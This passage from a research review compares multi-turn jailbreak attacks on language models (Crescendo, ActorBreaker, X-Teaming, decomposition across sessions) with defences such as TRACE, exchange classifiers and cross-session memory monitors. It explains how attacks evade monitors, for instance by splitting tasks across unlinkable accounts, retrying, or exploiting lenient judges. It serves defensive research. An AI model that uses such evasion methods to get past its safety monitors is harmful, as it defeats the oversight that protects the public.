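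A developer can have the tested model assess the conversation before each reply instead of adding a separate monitor. The method that needs the fewest resources is an instruction in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation. Ying and colleagues had tried one such instruction, the self-reminder, against RACE. Miah and colleagues adapted it to conversations with several turns and compared it with other defences on Llama 3.1 8B, using seven multi-turn attacks. The last column of the table shows how often the model fully answered harmless requests that sound sensitive. All figures are average percentages.

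| Defence | Attack success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 93.0 |
| Self-reminder for conversations | 44.0 | 61.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 for conversations | 55.1 | 90.3 |
| Control-theory filter | 50.6 | 87.5 |
| TRACE | 14.5 | 93.3 |

The reminder reduced attack success by 31 points, but the model then answered far fewer harmless requests. The reminder probably made the model more cautious about sensitive subjects in general rather than better at following how a conversation develops.

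TRACE depends on fine-tuning rather than on a prompt alone. Before every reply, the model lists any of 11 signs of manipulation it finds, including gradual escalation, a task split into innocent parts, and claims to special authority. It then scores an innocent and a hostile reading of the conversation, each from 1 to 10, and rates the overall risk from 1 to 5. A risk score of 1 or 2 leads to a full answer, 3 to a limited one, and 4 or 5 to a refusal. At the employee's third question, the innocent reading would be that a colleague is arranging to have the hall repainted, and the hostile one that someone is working out the launch date.

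The model's assessments changed during an attack much as the fourth explanation predicts. It found at least one sign of manipulation at 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. It allowed a full answer at 97% of first turns but refused at 76% of seventh turns. In harmless conversations it found almost no signs at any turn. However, attackers also tend to ask for harmful content more openly as the conversation goes on, so some of this rise may come from the latest question rather than from the accumulated evidence. Running the model on the same late questions without the earlier turns would show how much.

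TRACE also did reasonably well against the two attacks that Miah and colleagues left out of its training. The attacks' success rate fell from 80.8% to 20.0% for one that escalates in small steps, and from 48.3% to 19.2% for the analogy attack of Wu and colleagues. The assessment slows replies, though not by much in ordinary use. It took an average of 251 tokens (pieces of words) per turn in harmless conversations and 521 in attacks.

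The control-theory filter in the table uses a method that engineers developed to keep machines within safe limits. It represents the conversation as a point that moves through a space of meanings with each turn. During training, the filter learns a boundary around the safe region, and it intervenes when the conversation leaves that region. The results varied widely between attacks. The filter cut the success rate of ActorAttack from 45.0% to 7.5% and that of the attack from *ICON* from 86.7% to 7.5%. X-Teaming still succeeded 85.8% of the time, down from 90.8% without the filter, and Chain of Attack 87.4%, down from 98.3%. Miah and colleagues take this as a sign that the learned boundary carries over to some styles of attack but not others.

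Another option is a graph classifier, which extracts the people, places and things from the user's messages, connects them in a graph, and classifies the graph instead of the text. In the launch example, the hall, the sales team and the couriers would each be a point in the graph. This could work well against attacks such as ActorAttack, whose questions follow connections between named things. Miah and colleagues mention the approach but did not include it in their comparison. Zhang and colleagues object that existing defences against multi-turn attacks, including graph classifiers, do not generalise well across models and types of attack.

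Zhang and colleagues propose cumulative query auditing, a method that checks for harm that builds up over several requests. It blocked at least 44.8% of their own attacks and at most 64.8% of other multi-turn attacks, which is better than the earlier defences they tried. The monitors in the DecomposedHarm tests caught well over 90%. The attacks and the ways of counting differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the designs, but they suggest that "surprisingly easy" describes only the DecomposedHarm dataset.

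### Judging a reply together with its question

Two messages can also reveal together what neither reveals alone. Suppose the employee has the list of hall bookings and asks which one is for the launch. If the assistant replies "the third", a filter that checks only replies finds nothing to block, but the question and reply together tell the employee the date.

Anthropic's classifiers had this weakness. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used one classifier for the user's messages and another for the model's replies. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that attackers got past the first by scattering pieces of a harmful request through a longer text, and past the second by having the model disguise its reply so that it made sense only next to the question. The researchers replaced both with an exchange classifier,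 which checks the user's message and then the reply as the model generates it, in the context of the conversation so far.

Anthropic had people try to break both versions with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight such questions, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The testers found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts against the two separate classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier. The rate fell by about half, but the difference could be due to chance, since even at the older system's rate there would be only about four in 226,000 attempts.

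The time testers needed is also suggestive. They found four attacks that worked on all eight questions against the older system, after an average of 27 hours each, but only one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The two systems protected different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference.

A classifier that checks a reply while the model is writing it has to decide before the exchange is complete, but each of its training examples has one label for the whole exchange. In the launch example, the employee and the colleague with the paint begin with the same two questions, and only one of their conversations is labelled "harmful". Ordinary training would push the classifier towards a 50% suspicion of everyone who asks these questions. Cunningham and colleagues trained a small additional classifier on the tested model's internal activity,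 using a formula that gives most weight to the points where the classifier is most confident of harm. This classifier can treat a shared opening as harmless and change its verdict later. The method may partly solve the problem of early alarms that Pramod and colleagues found, although nobody seems to have tried it on DecomposedHarm.

In the final system, this small classifier checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger one. Together they used about 3.5% of the computing power of the two older classifiers. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. In a trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025 to January 2026, the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal.

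That is 200 times lower than the 10% of harmless sequences that Pramod and colleagues allowed their monitors to flag. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because most real requests have nothing to do with weapons, whereas the harmless sequences in DecomposedHarm are counterparts to harmful ones. The lower rate still gives an idea of what a company accepts in practice, though it was probably easier to reach because the classifiers cover only a few subjects. Cunningham and colleagues do not report multi-turn attacks separately. They also counted an attack as successful only if the replies themselves contained detailed answers to the harmful questions, so their results do not cover an attacker who collects permitted replies and works out the answer himself.

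## Whether the planned path or the number of attempts explains success

All four explanations assume that the attacker's path gets him the answer, but the path may add little. Multi-turn attacks usually get several attempts at each goal and more time to work on the model than a single message allows, and a lenient judge may count the successes. An attack with no plan might do nearly as well with the same advantages. If so, a developer can gain a lot by limiting retries. Otherwise, the developer needs a check that follows the conversation.

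Suppose the firm's assistant is unreliable and gives away the launch date in one conversation out of ten, whatever the employee asks about. After ten conversations, he has a 65% chance of knowing the date. He will probably credit the questions he asked in the conversation that worked, although they had nothing to do with it. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

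1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This formula fits some published results well. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attack succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with five, and attributes the gain to gradual steering and to learning from the model's replies. If each attempt had a 35% chance of success, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 88% of the time. The match may be a coincidence, since turns in one conversation depend on each other, but the two success rates alone are no reason to prefer the steering explanation.

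*David vs. Goliath* (2026) compares single messages with conversations more directly, in a different setting where one AI agent learns by trial and error to persuade another to act against its safeguards. On the hardest tasks, the attacker's best success rate during training was 73.1% with a single message and 77.4% with up to three turns. The single-message attacker could write much longer texts but settled on instructions of about 70 tokens. The extra turns added little, at least when the goal was to get an agent to act rather than to extract an answer.

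### Three tries and six types of actor

A similar check is possible for ActorBreaker, the attack through related topics, because Ren and colleagues also ran it with starting points from only one type of actor at a time. The table gives these success rates in per cent. The second-last row applies the formula to their average, and the last row gives the overall result with three actors per goal.

| Type of actor | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
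|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | 54 | 44 | 46 | 54 |
| Execution | 62 | 50 | 44 | 46 |
| Distribution | 72 | 52 | 66 | 62 |
| Reception | 54 | 42 | 40 | 54 |
| Facilitation | 68 | 44 | 60 | 68 |
| Regulation | 44 | 32 | 34 | 48 |
| Average | 59 | 44 | 48 | 55 |
| Three independent tries at the average | 93 | 82 | 86 | 91 |
| Overall result | 78.5 | 84.5 | 79.0 | 85.5 |

On GPT-4o, three independent tries would account for almost the whole result. On GPT-3.5, the formula for independent tries gives a 93% success rate, but the attack reached only 78.5%, so the tries can't be independent. The two Llama models fall between these two cases.

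It is unclear from the paper whether the two sets of results are comparable. For the results by type, Ren and colleagues sampled three actors of that type for each goal. If they counted a goal as reached when any of the three conversations worked, the 44% already includes three attempts, and the formula wrongly adds more. The two sets may also use different numbers of goals. The rates by type are all even percentages, which fits 50 goals, while the overall rates are multiples of 0.5 percentage points, which fits 200.

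A better check is a test in which the researchers added the types one at a time. The table shows the results for GPT-4o in per cent, next to those expected if the tries were independent.

| Types of actor in use | Reported | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | 44 | 44 |
| Adding execution | 58 | 72 |
| Adding distribution | 68 | 87 |
| Adding reception | 74 | 92 |
| Adding facilitation | 78 | 96 |
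| Adding regulation | 80 | 97 |

Ren and colleagues conclude from the rising total that each type of actor finds different weaknesses. But the total would also rise if the types were interchangeable and some goals were easier than others. The first few attempts would reach the easy goals, and later attempts would go to goals that the attack rarely reaches. A run with six sets of creation actors would help to separate these explanations. If it also reached 80%, the variety of actors would not matter.

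Longer conversations also helped. When the researchers raised the limit from two questions to five, success rose from 41.5% to 78.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 67.0% to 79.0% on Llama 3 8B. They attribute the gains to the attack having more options and so a better chance of finding a path that works, which is close to what the sceptic would say.

### The same budget for every attack

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five published attacks on 159 HarmBench behaviours under two sets of conditions. In the first, each attack ran in its original configuration, which allowed up to 50 exchanges with the tested model. In the second, every attack had at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and could not restart after failing. The paper also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule that counted a success only if three different judges agreed.

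The table gives the success rates on GPT-4o in per cent. Foot-in-the-Door is an attack that asks for slightly more at each step.

| Attack | Own budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Own budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 |
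| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 59.8 |

Chain of Attack comes first under its own conditions and Crescendo fourth. With a small budget and three judges, Crescendo comes first.

The small budget hurt ActorBreaker most, because the attack could no longer switch to another actor when a path failed. The formula predicts the size of this loss well. Three independent tries at 30.8% would succeed on 66.9% of goals, and the attack reached 64.8% with its own, larger budget. The same calculation predicts 38.8% for GPT-5 (observed 35.2%), 55.9% for Llama 3 70B (observed 59.8%) and 58.1% for Llama 3 8B (observed 52.2%). This assumes that the larger budget included the original three actors. The smaller budget also limited retries, so the close match may be partly luck, but it is still good evidence that much of ActorBreaker's reported strength comes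 from having several tries.

The number of attempts explains the other results less well. Crescendo did about as well with the small budget as with the large one. If only the number of attempts mattered, attacks with equal budgets would also succeed at similar rates, but they did not. With equal budgets and a single judge, Crescendo succeeded on 30.8% of goals against Claude Sonnet 4.5, and X-Teaming on 3.1%. Against Gemini 3 Flash, Crescendo succeeded on 73.0% and X-Teaming on 53.5%, while against GPT-5 X-Teaming led by 32.7% to 25.2%. How the attacker asks evidently matters, although the best way varies with the model.

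Zhang and colleagues tested which part of an attack matters most by replacing parts of Crescendo, one at a time, with the corresponding part of another attack. Replacing the part that writes the questions lowered success substantially. Changing how the attack reworded failed questions, or when it retried and restarted, made less difference. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each question in response to the model's last reply, whereas the other three attacks draft their questions in advance. The researchers suggest that this may be why the first two did better. If so, reacting to replies helps more than having a detailed plan, and the fixed plan that Ren and colleagues emphasise in ActorBreaker may contribute less than they think.

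A further test compared two ways of using extra attempts. Crescendo repeated the same general strategy up to 15 times, with some randomness in the wording, while X-Teaming started each run with a new persona and plan. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs and X-Teaming took longer, but both ended at about the same level. X-Teaming's different plans also led to similar conversations. On GPT-4o, the first questions in its runs had an average similarity of 0.77, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, compared with 0.81 for Crescendo. Averaged over all turns, the similarity was 0.81 for X-Teaming and 0.82 for Crescendo. Zhang and colleagues think the conversations may have converged on the harmful subject itself.

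### Lenient judges

The choice of judge changed some results more than the budget did. When three judges had to agree, Foot-in-the-Door's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6%, and Chain of Attack's from 92.5% to 49.1%. Both attacks come with a judge that answers only yes or no. Success rates fell much less for Crescendo and X-Teaming, which used a judge with a five-point scale. Chain of Attack's judge found less than half as many successes in Foot-in-the-Door's conversations as Foot-in-the-Door's own judge did. A judge designed alongside an attack may fit that attack too well.

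Ren and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale. ActorBreaker's success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 96% when judged by OpenAI's moderation tool, 70% by human raters and 56% by Llama Guard 2.

Requiring three judges to agree also has a weakness, because it can only lower the count. MT-JailBench used language models as judges throughout, so the lowest figures in its comparison may be too low.

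The judge used within an attack can also inflate the measured success rate. Many attacks have a judge score every reply and stop as soon as it reports success. If this judge wrongly accepts one harmless reply in twenty, an attack that gets ten harmless replies has about a 40% chance of at least one false success, and it stops at the first. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA-Auto*, call this "hacking the evaluator rather than jailbreaking the victim". They note that a language model judge can give different verdicts on the same text even at its least random setting, and that the problem is worse when the same judge also decides the final score.

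How researchers count successes makes a similar difference. Some count a goal as reached if any of the first ten replies is harmful, which gives a ten-turn conversation ten chances to succeed. Others judge only the last reply. *SEMA-Auto* bases its main figures on the last reply, with either one or ten attempts per goal.

Feng and colleagues trained an attacker model to decide for itself when it had succeeded, so that it would not depend on a judge during the attack. Separate judges then scored the last reply. The attacker succeeded in one attempt on 76.0% of AdvBench requests to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with an average of 3.0 turns. The best attack with a fixed plan reached 54.8% in seven turns, and the best attack that used a judge along the way reached 43.8% in 3.7 turns. The most successful attack was also the shortest, which counts against the idea that long conversations alone weaken a model's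 refusals.

The researchers also tested newer models that resist attacks better. Against GPT-oss-120B, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the attacker succeeded on an average of 59.6% of HarmBench goals in one attempt. This is evidence that multi-turn attacks still work on recent models. However, the researchers had trained the attacker separately against each model, so the one attempt came after practice on the same model. They gave the rival attacks the same chance to train, which makes the comparison between attacks fairer but does not show how well an attacker would do without that practice.

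### Keeping the length fixed and changing the order

Li and colleagues compared conversations in which the attacker arranged the questions differently but used a similar number of turns or a similar budget. They contrasted two explanations. One is accumulation, where any long conversation weakens the model's refusals. The other is organisation, where the order and content of the questions matter even if the length stays the same. GPT-4o scored the replies on a five-point scale, and a conversation counted as a success if any reply scored 4 or 5. This is more lenient than Ren and colleagues' requirement of a 5.

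The first test compared a direct request, repeated asking and Foot-in-the-Door on 100 harmful behaviours. Repeated asking meant rewording the refused request up to ten times without adding harmless context. Success rates are in per cent.

| Approach | Llama 3 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 34 | 43 | 12 | 5 |
| Repeated asking | 37 | 45 | 18 | 9 |
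| Foot-in-the-Door | 96 | 82 | 71 | 44 |

Asking repeatedly raised the success rate by at most six points over a direct request, while gradual escalation raised it by 39 to 62 points. This is the clearest evidence against the view that any long conversation will work.

The result for repeated asking is weaker evidence against the view that the number of attempts matters. If attempts were independent, at least one in ten would succeed 72% of the time on GPT-4o, where direct requests succeed 12% of the time, and 40% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, where they succeed 5% of the time. Foot-in-the-Door reached 71% and 44%. Repeated asking fell far short of these figures, presumably because its attempts were not independent. They took place in one conversation, so earlier refusals stayed in the model's context, and Wu and colleagues had found that an earlier refusal makes another more likely. Ten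 new conversations might do much better than ten rewordings in one. They would probably not reach 72% on GPT-4o, since a model is likely to refuse some requests every time, but only a test could show how close they come.

Li and colleagues' result also depends heavily on which responses their judge, GPT-4o, classifies as harmful. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Foot-in-the-Door's measured success rate fell more than any other attack's under the three-judge rule. The same drop may not apply here, because Li and colleagues used a different judge.

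The second test varied the questions asked before each of 50 harmful requests. The attacker asked preparatory questions that became steadily more harmful, repeated mild ones, or asked questions of mixed severity in random order. On Llama 3, the rising order succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 46% for repeated mild questions and 48% for the random order. Li and colleagues' results include ties, although they write that the rising order did best on all seven models. Repeated mild questions tied with it on both Vicuna models, at 96% and 100%, and the random order tied with it on Mistral, at 100%. On Qwen2, the rising order led repeated mild questions by only two requests out of 50.

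On the two Vicuna models, random order reduced success to 24% and 28%, so a badly placed question can make an attack fail. But mild questions alone were enough and escalation added nothing, so accumulation explains these results at least as well as organisation. All seven models in this test are small open ones, mostly from 2023 and 2024.

Both tests are about escalation, in which the questions become more harmful step by step. Neither covers a path through related topics, where the wording of each question may stay harmless, or a path made of reasoning tasks. Finding that a rising order works better than a random one does not show that the photographer's diary is a better route to the launch date than the hall calendar.

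### Removing parts of the plan

Li and colleagues tested ActorAttack, which uses related topics, on DeepSeek V3, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. As they increased the number of actors from one to five, success rose on all three models and then levelled off. They suggest that extra paths mainly raise the chance of finding one that works. A goal counted as reached if any path succeeded, so each additional actor was also an additional attempt, and the result fits the sceptic's view.

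Li and colleagues then kept three actors and removed the self-talk step, which drafts the conversation in advance (they call the draft a reasoning chain). Success fell on all three models, and by more than when they reduced the number of actors. Because the number of actors stayed the same, this is the best evidence that the planning in ActorAttack contributes to success independently of the number of actors. However, they give the results in a chart without exact values, and the attacker model may just write worse questions without a draft. The test doesn't show that a well-written path through related topics beats an equally well-written conversation of another kind.

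Their last test compared three versions of X-Teaming, all with the same seven-turn limit and number of retries. The first followed one fixed plan. The second chose from a pool of plans, mostly by how well each had scored so far. In the third, an attacker model read the full history and chose what to do next. The results are again percentages of 100 behaviours.

| Version | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 3.1 Flash |
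|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed plan | 77 | 54 | 47 | 27 |
| Pool of plans, chosen by score | 81 | 64 | 60 | 34 |
| Attacker model with the full history | 98 | 82 | 70 | 47 |

Success rose at each step on every model, although the first step added only four behaviours on DeepSeek V3. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that reacting to replies helps. But moving from one fixed plan to an attacker model with the full history changed the number of available plans, how they were chosen and which model chose them, so the test can't show which of these changes produced the gain, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A larger pool of plans also gives the attacker more things to try, even with the number of retries fixed.

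### A test that could decide between them

Comparing figures from separate papers will not settle the dispute. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out conditions under which attack success rates can be compared, and argue that many published conclusions rest on comparisons of unlike things or on measurements of doubtful validity. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), they found that these conditions are rarely met. It adds that small evaluations give unreliable comparisons. With 50 goals, a measured success rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate between about 36% and 64%.

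A decisive experiment would give one attacker model the same goals and the same number of new conversations and messages in four conditions. In the first, the attacker would reword the direct request in a new conversation each time. In the second, it would make the request after a harmless conversation on an unrelated subject, as long as the planned one. In the third, it would ask the questions from a planned path in random order, and in the fourth, it would ask them in their proper order. If the first condition did as well as the fourth, the number of attempts would explain the success. If the second did as well, conversation length would explain it. If the third did as well, the choice of topics would matter but their order would not. People who did not know which condition a reply came from would have to check it against the original goal, to catch lenient judging and conversations that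 had drifted from the goal.

The experiment would also have to include current models. Of the tests discussed here, *SEMA-Auto* covers the newest models but compares complete attacks, while the tests that isolate parts of an attack mostly use older models. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) already partly meets the requirement for equal attempts. It gives each multi-turn attack one attempt per goal and at most five turns, and adjusts the single-message attacks so that they query the tested model about as many times.

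The answer may also differ between models. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) used an attack based on simulated conversations and raised the number of attempts per goal from 10 to 100. Stronger models took more attempts to break, so limiting attempts protected them considerably. A limit helped weaker models little, because most of their failures came early. The gains from extra attempts shrank quickly, especially on the smaller models.

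## Whether a monitor with memory can separate attackers from ordinary users

If an attacker splits his questions over several sessions, developers could give a monitor a longer memory, covering all of a user's sessions or even all users' sessions. Some researchers think a monitor with enough memory can find the pieces of a harmful task and judge them together. Others object that ordinary users ask for the same pieces, and that a provider can't always tell which requests belong together.

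Linking sessions has exposed an attack at least once. In a case that Anthropic published in November 2025, attackers with thirty targets around the world gave its programming agent, Claude Code, small tasks that looked like defensive security work. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic later identified the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. To prevent harm, a monitor would have to link the sessions while the requests are still arriving.

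### Grouping similar requests from many accounts

Brown and colleagues built a monitor of this kind for AI agents. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then converts the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It uses the embedding to add the request to the nearest cluster of earlier requests from all accounts, or to start a new cluster if none is close enough. The system keeps the most suspicious entries in each cluster. If the new request looks suspicious, or if its cluster has enough moderately suspicious entries from other accounts, a language model reads the entries together and decides whether to refuse. About 99% of requests don't reach this last step, so they take hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor.

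The researchers tested the monitor with memory on attacks that solved cybersecurity exercises piece by piece, hidden among logs of ordinary coding and web tasks. With ten ordinary conversations for every harmful one, it caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of the ordinary conversations. The same monitor without memory caught 75% at a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. With a hundred ordinary conversations for every harmful one, the monitor with memory caught 66% at a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, compared with 55% without memory. To catch 85%, it had to refuse something in 4.3% of ordinary conversations, compared with 9.0% for the monitor without memory.

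Memory roughly halved the false alarms at the same catch rate. But these figures probably overstate how well both monitors work. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its requests, even if the attacker already had most of the pieces. The ordinary traffic came largely from collections of coding and web tasks, and probably included few people doing the same kind of security work as the attackers.

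Six people then spent two months trying to get past the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. Their attempts showed that the monitor sometimes divided one attack among several neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous entries stayed in its memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers tried to fix both weaknesses. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks more often as related attempts accumulated in other sessions, because the testers reused variants of the same message. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

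### Searching by purpose instead of topic

Grouping requests by similar meaning works badly when the pieces of a task have little in common. Questions about hall bookings and courier arrivals, for example, wouldn't normally be grouped together. Two research teams have therefore trained embedding models to place requests close together when they serve the same purpose.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, use no account data. One model groups the pieces of a harmful task. A second model, which they left unchanged, guards against false alarms by checking whether requests are merely about the same subject. They report catching more than 76% of harmful tasks with a false-alarm rate below 0.2%. The test tasks were new to the system, but they came from the same data sets as the training tasks and were split into pieces by the same models, which may have made them easier to recognise than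 real attacks.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, first showed that refusals do little to stop harmful tasks that are split into parts. They took 600 harmful goals, 50 from each of twelve areas, and had a model without safety training split each into five neutral subquestions. They then put all 3,000 subquestions separately to each of eight models. The models answered 89.7% of them without any sign of refusal and refused 3.2% outright. The remaining 7.2% of replies contained a refusal but still gave useful information. GPT-5.2 gave such replies most often, 19.2% of the time.

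Their defence keeps a store of past requests. For each new request, a small embedding model retrieves the five stored requests most likely to serve the same purpose. A guard model then checks whether all six together point to a harmful task. The researchers tested this on 2,005 reworded subquestions from 334 tasks held out of the training data, half of them harmful. These were not the 600 goals from the attack experiment. The table gives the results in per cent.

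| Guard model | Harmful subquestions caught | Harmless subquestions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 72.0 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.1 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | 58.5 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5 | 9.0 |

With Llama as the guard, the share of harmful subquestions caught rose from 49.5% with one retrieved request to 76.5% with five. Llama still made errors when the researchers gave it five requests known to come from the same task. It caught 77.5% of the harmful subquestions, and the reported precision implies that it also flagged about 5% of the harmless ones.

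They also hid the test subquestions among 50,000 queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The closest match came from the right task 95.7% of the time. This fell to 77.2% when they added five requests per subquestion that looked similar but belonged to other tasks, so similar requests reduced accuracy more than a large volume of unrelated ones. The researchers measured only retrieval in this test, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate for real traffic.

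### The same requests from innocent people

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026), co-written by the lead researcher on TwinGate, presents the strongest case against relying on memory. It examines what the best possible monitor could do if attackers used accounts that the provider can't connect.

Suppose three accounts ask the firm's assistant about the hall, sales leave and couriers. The employee may be behind all three, or they may belong to three colleagues who never share the answers. If the requests, accounts and timing are the same in both cases, so is the log, and a monitor that relies on it must treat the cases alike. It will either let the employee finish or refuse an innocent colleague. Reading the assistant's draft replies doesn't help, because those would also be the same. The cases differ only in who receives the answers,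 which the provider can't see.

This is a problem however the monitor groups requests. If it keeps a separate record for each account, the employee's three accounts look like three harmless users. If it keeps one record for the whole firm, that record will soon include questions about the hall and about leave, and the monitor will then refuse everyone who asks about couriers.

Sun and colleagues derive the lowest attack success rate that any monitor can reach under these conditions:

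lowest attack success rate = 1 − B/D

B is the number of honest requests the provider is willing to refuse, and D is the number it would have to refuse to stop every attack. If B is larger than D, the rate is zero. Withholding one piece is enough to spoil a task, so the provider can refuse the fewest honest requests by withholding the piece that the fewest honest people need. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one month 200 colleagues ask about the hall, 50 about leave and 10 about couriers. The firm can stop the employee by refusing every courier question, so D is 10. If it is willing to refuse only five honest requests on average, its best option is to toss a coin at the start of the month and refuse either all courier questions or none. The employee then succeeds half the time.

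The formula assumes that the attacker tries each piece once, has no other way to complete the task, and needs pieces that no other harmful task shares. Most importantly, it assumes that nothing in the log reveals which of the matching requests is the attacker's. If harmful tasks do share pieces, one refusal can block several of them, which helps the provider.

That last assumption may often fail. If colleagues who ask about couriers have used the same accounts for years and the employee's request comes from a new one, the monitor can answer the familiar accounts and refuse the new one. In the researchers' data, an ideal monitor that stopped all single-attempt attacks had to refuse 0.8% of matching honest requests when those came from stable, recognisable accounts, and 17.5% when they also came from new accounts. How well a monitor with memory can work depends heavily on how many honest users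 are newcomers, and most of the honest requests it refuses come from them.

Retries help the attacker. Even when honest accounts are recognisable and the provider may refuse at most 1% of honest requests, the attacker's lowest possible success rate rises to 37% with two attempts at each piece and 92% with sixteen. This increase depends on how the provider counts refusals. Honest users also retry, and each refusal uses up part of the 1%. If the provider counts only the honest users who never get an answer, the number of retries no longer affects the attacker's lowest possible success rate. A limit on refused requests may therefore be the wrong one to set.

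### How ten monitors did

Sun and colleagues tested this with 91 synthetic programming tasks in cybersecurity. Commercial models refused each task when asked for it outright but supplied its pieces when asked for them separately. The researchers also generated 11,393 requests for the same pieces in harmless settings, such as ordinary company work. They allowed each monitor to refuse at most 1% of these matching requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The table gives some of the results, in per cent, for attackers who had one attempt at each piece. The last two rows show an artificial monitor that always correctly identifies which piece a request is for.

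| Monitor | Attack success | Matching honest requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| TwinGate | 100 | 0 |
| Version of the cluster monitor by Brown and colleagues | 100 | 0 |
| Version of the cumulative monitor by Chen and colleagues | 97.6 | 0.6 |
| Perfect recognition, one record per account | 100 | 0 |
| Perfect recognition, one record for everyone | 0 | 22.3 |

Three other monitors reduced attack success to about 94% but refused more matching requests than the limit allowed. The researchers also looked for the best threshold in hindsight on eleven new families of tasks. Attacks succeeded 96% of the time when 1% of matching requests were refused, and 60% of the time when 10% were refused. Stopping all the attacks required refusing 65% of matching requests.

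Most of the monitors could tell requests for the relevant pieces from unrelated traffic very well, but they couldn't tell an attacker's request from an honest one for the same piece. On the new tasks, they refused both at nearly the same rate, with a median ratio of 1.03.

However, the design of the experiment largely guaranteed this last result. The researchers kept the traffic fixed and rotated which of the matching requests counted as the attacker's, so the text could not reveal who the attacker was. The experiment therefore shows what happens if attackers and honest users are indistinguishable, but it doesn't test whether they are. The researchers also constructed the honest requests, with at least ten for each of the attacker's. When they reduced this to one for each on the new tasks, the cumulative monitor lowered attack success to 40%, although it rose again to 84% with five attempts.

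The comparison also put some of the monitors at a disadvantage. All four that used a language model as judge used the same very small one, which received only the first 400 characters of each request. The constructed honest requests began with a standard introduction, so the text almost always broke off before the actual question. Sun and colleagues found this flaw, but after they removed the introduction, the judges still could not tell the attackers' original requests from the honest ones. The 100% figure for the cluster monitor is still weak evidence about the original version, which used a stronger judge.

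The results conflict mostly because the studies chose different ordinary users. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, few ordinary users wanted the same information as the attackers, while Sun and colleagues matched each attacker with at least ten honest users for each piece of information. Real traffic is probably somewhere between the two and varies by subject. For example, many people need general facts about chemistry, but few ask for the settings of one particular machine.

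### When false alarms outnumber catches

Attacks are rare, so a monitor can have a low false-alarm rate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. In a hypothetical example, a provider has a million conversations a day, 100 of which belong to attacks, and its monitor catches 80 of the 100.

| False-alarm rate | Ordinary conversations flagged | False alarms for each attack conversation caught |
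|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 125 |
| 0.2% | about 2,000 | 25 |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 6 |

Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, only about one alarm in seven is correct. The monitor would need a rate of 0.008% for half of its alarms to be correct.

The tests so far used a much higher share of attacks than real traffic probably contains. Brown and colleagues had at most a hundred ordinary conversations for each harmful one, and Liao and colleagues used slightly more harmful subquestions than harmless ones. A lower share of attacks doesn't by itself change a monitor's false-alarm rate, but it makes each alarm less likely to be correct. With shared memory, more traffic can also raise the false-alarm rate, because the monitor has more unrelated requests that it could link by mistake.

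If human reviewers spent five minutes on each alarm, 10,000 alarms a day would occupy about a hundred of them full-time, and they would spend nearly all of that time reading the conversations of innocent people. A provider might accept this for a few very dangerous subjects, but is unlikely to accept it for everything a model refuses.

The average false-block rate also doesn't show who gets blocked. Suppose 1% of honest requests are for something that is also a piece of a harmful task. A monitor that refused 22.3% of those and no other honest requests would have an overall false-block rate of only 0.22%, but it would turn away more than a fifth of the requests from people who need that information. Many of these people would probably be nurses, chemists or security engineers, who would be refused repeatedly.

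### Asking what the user wants to do

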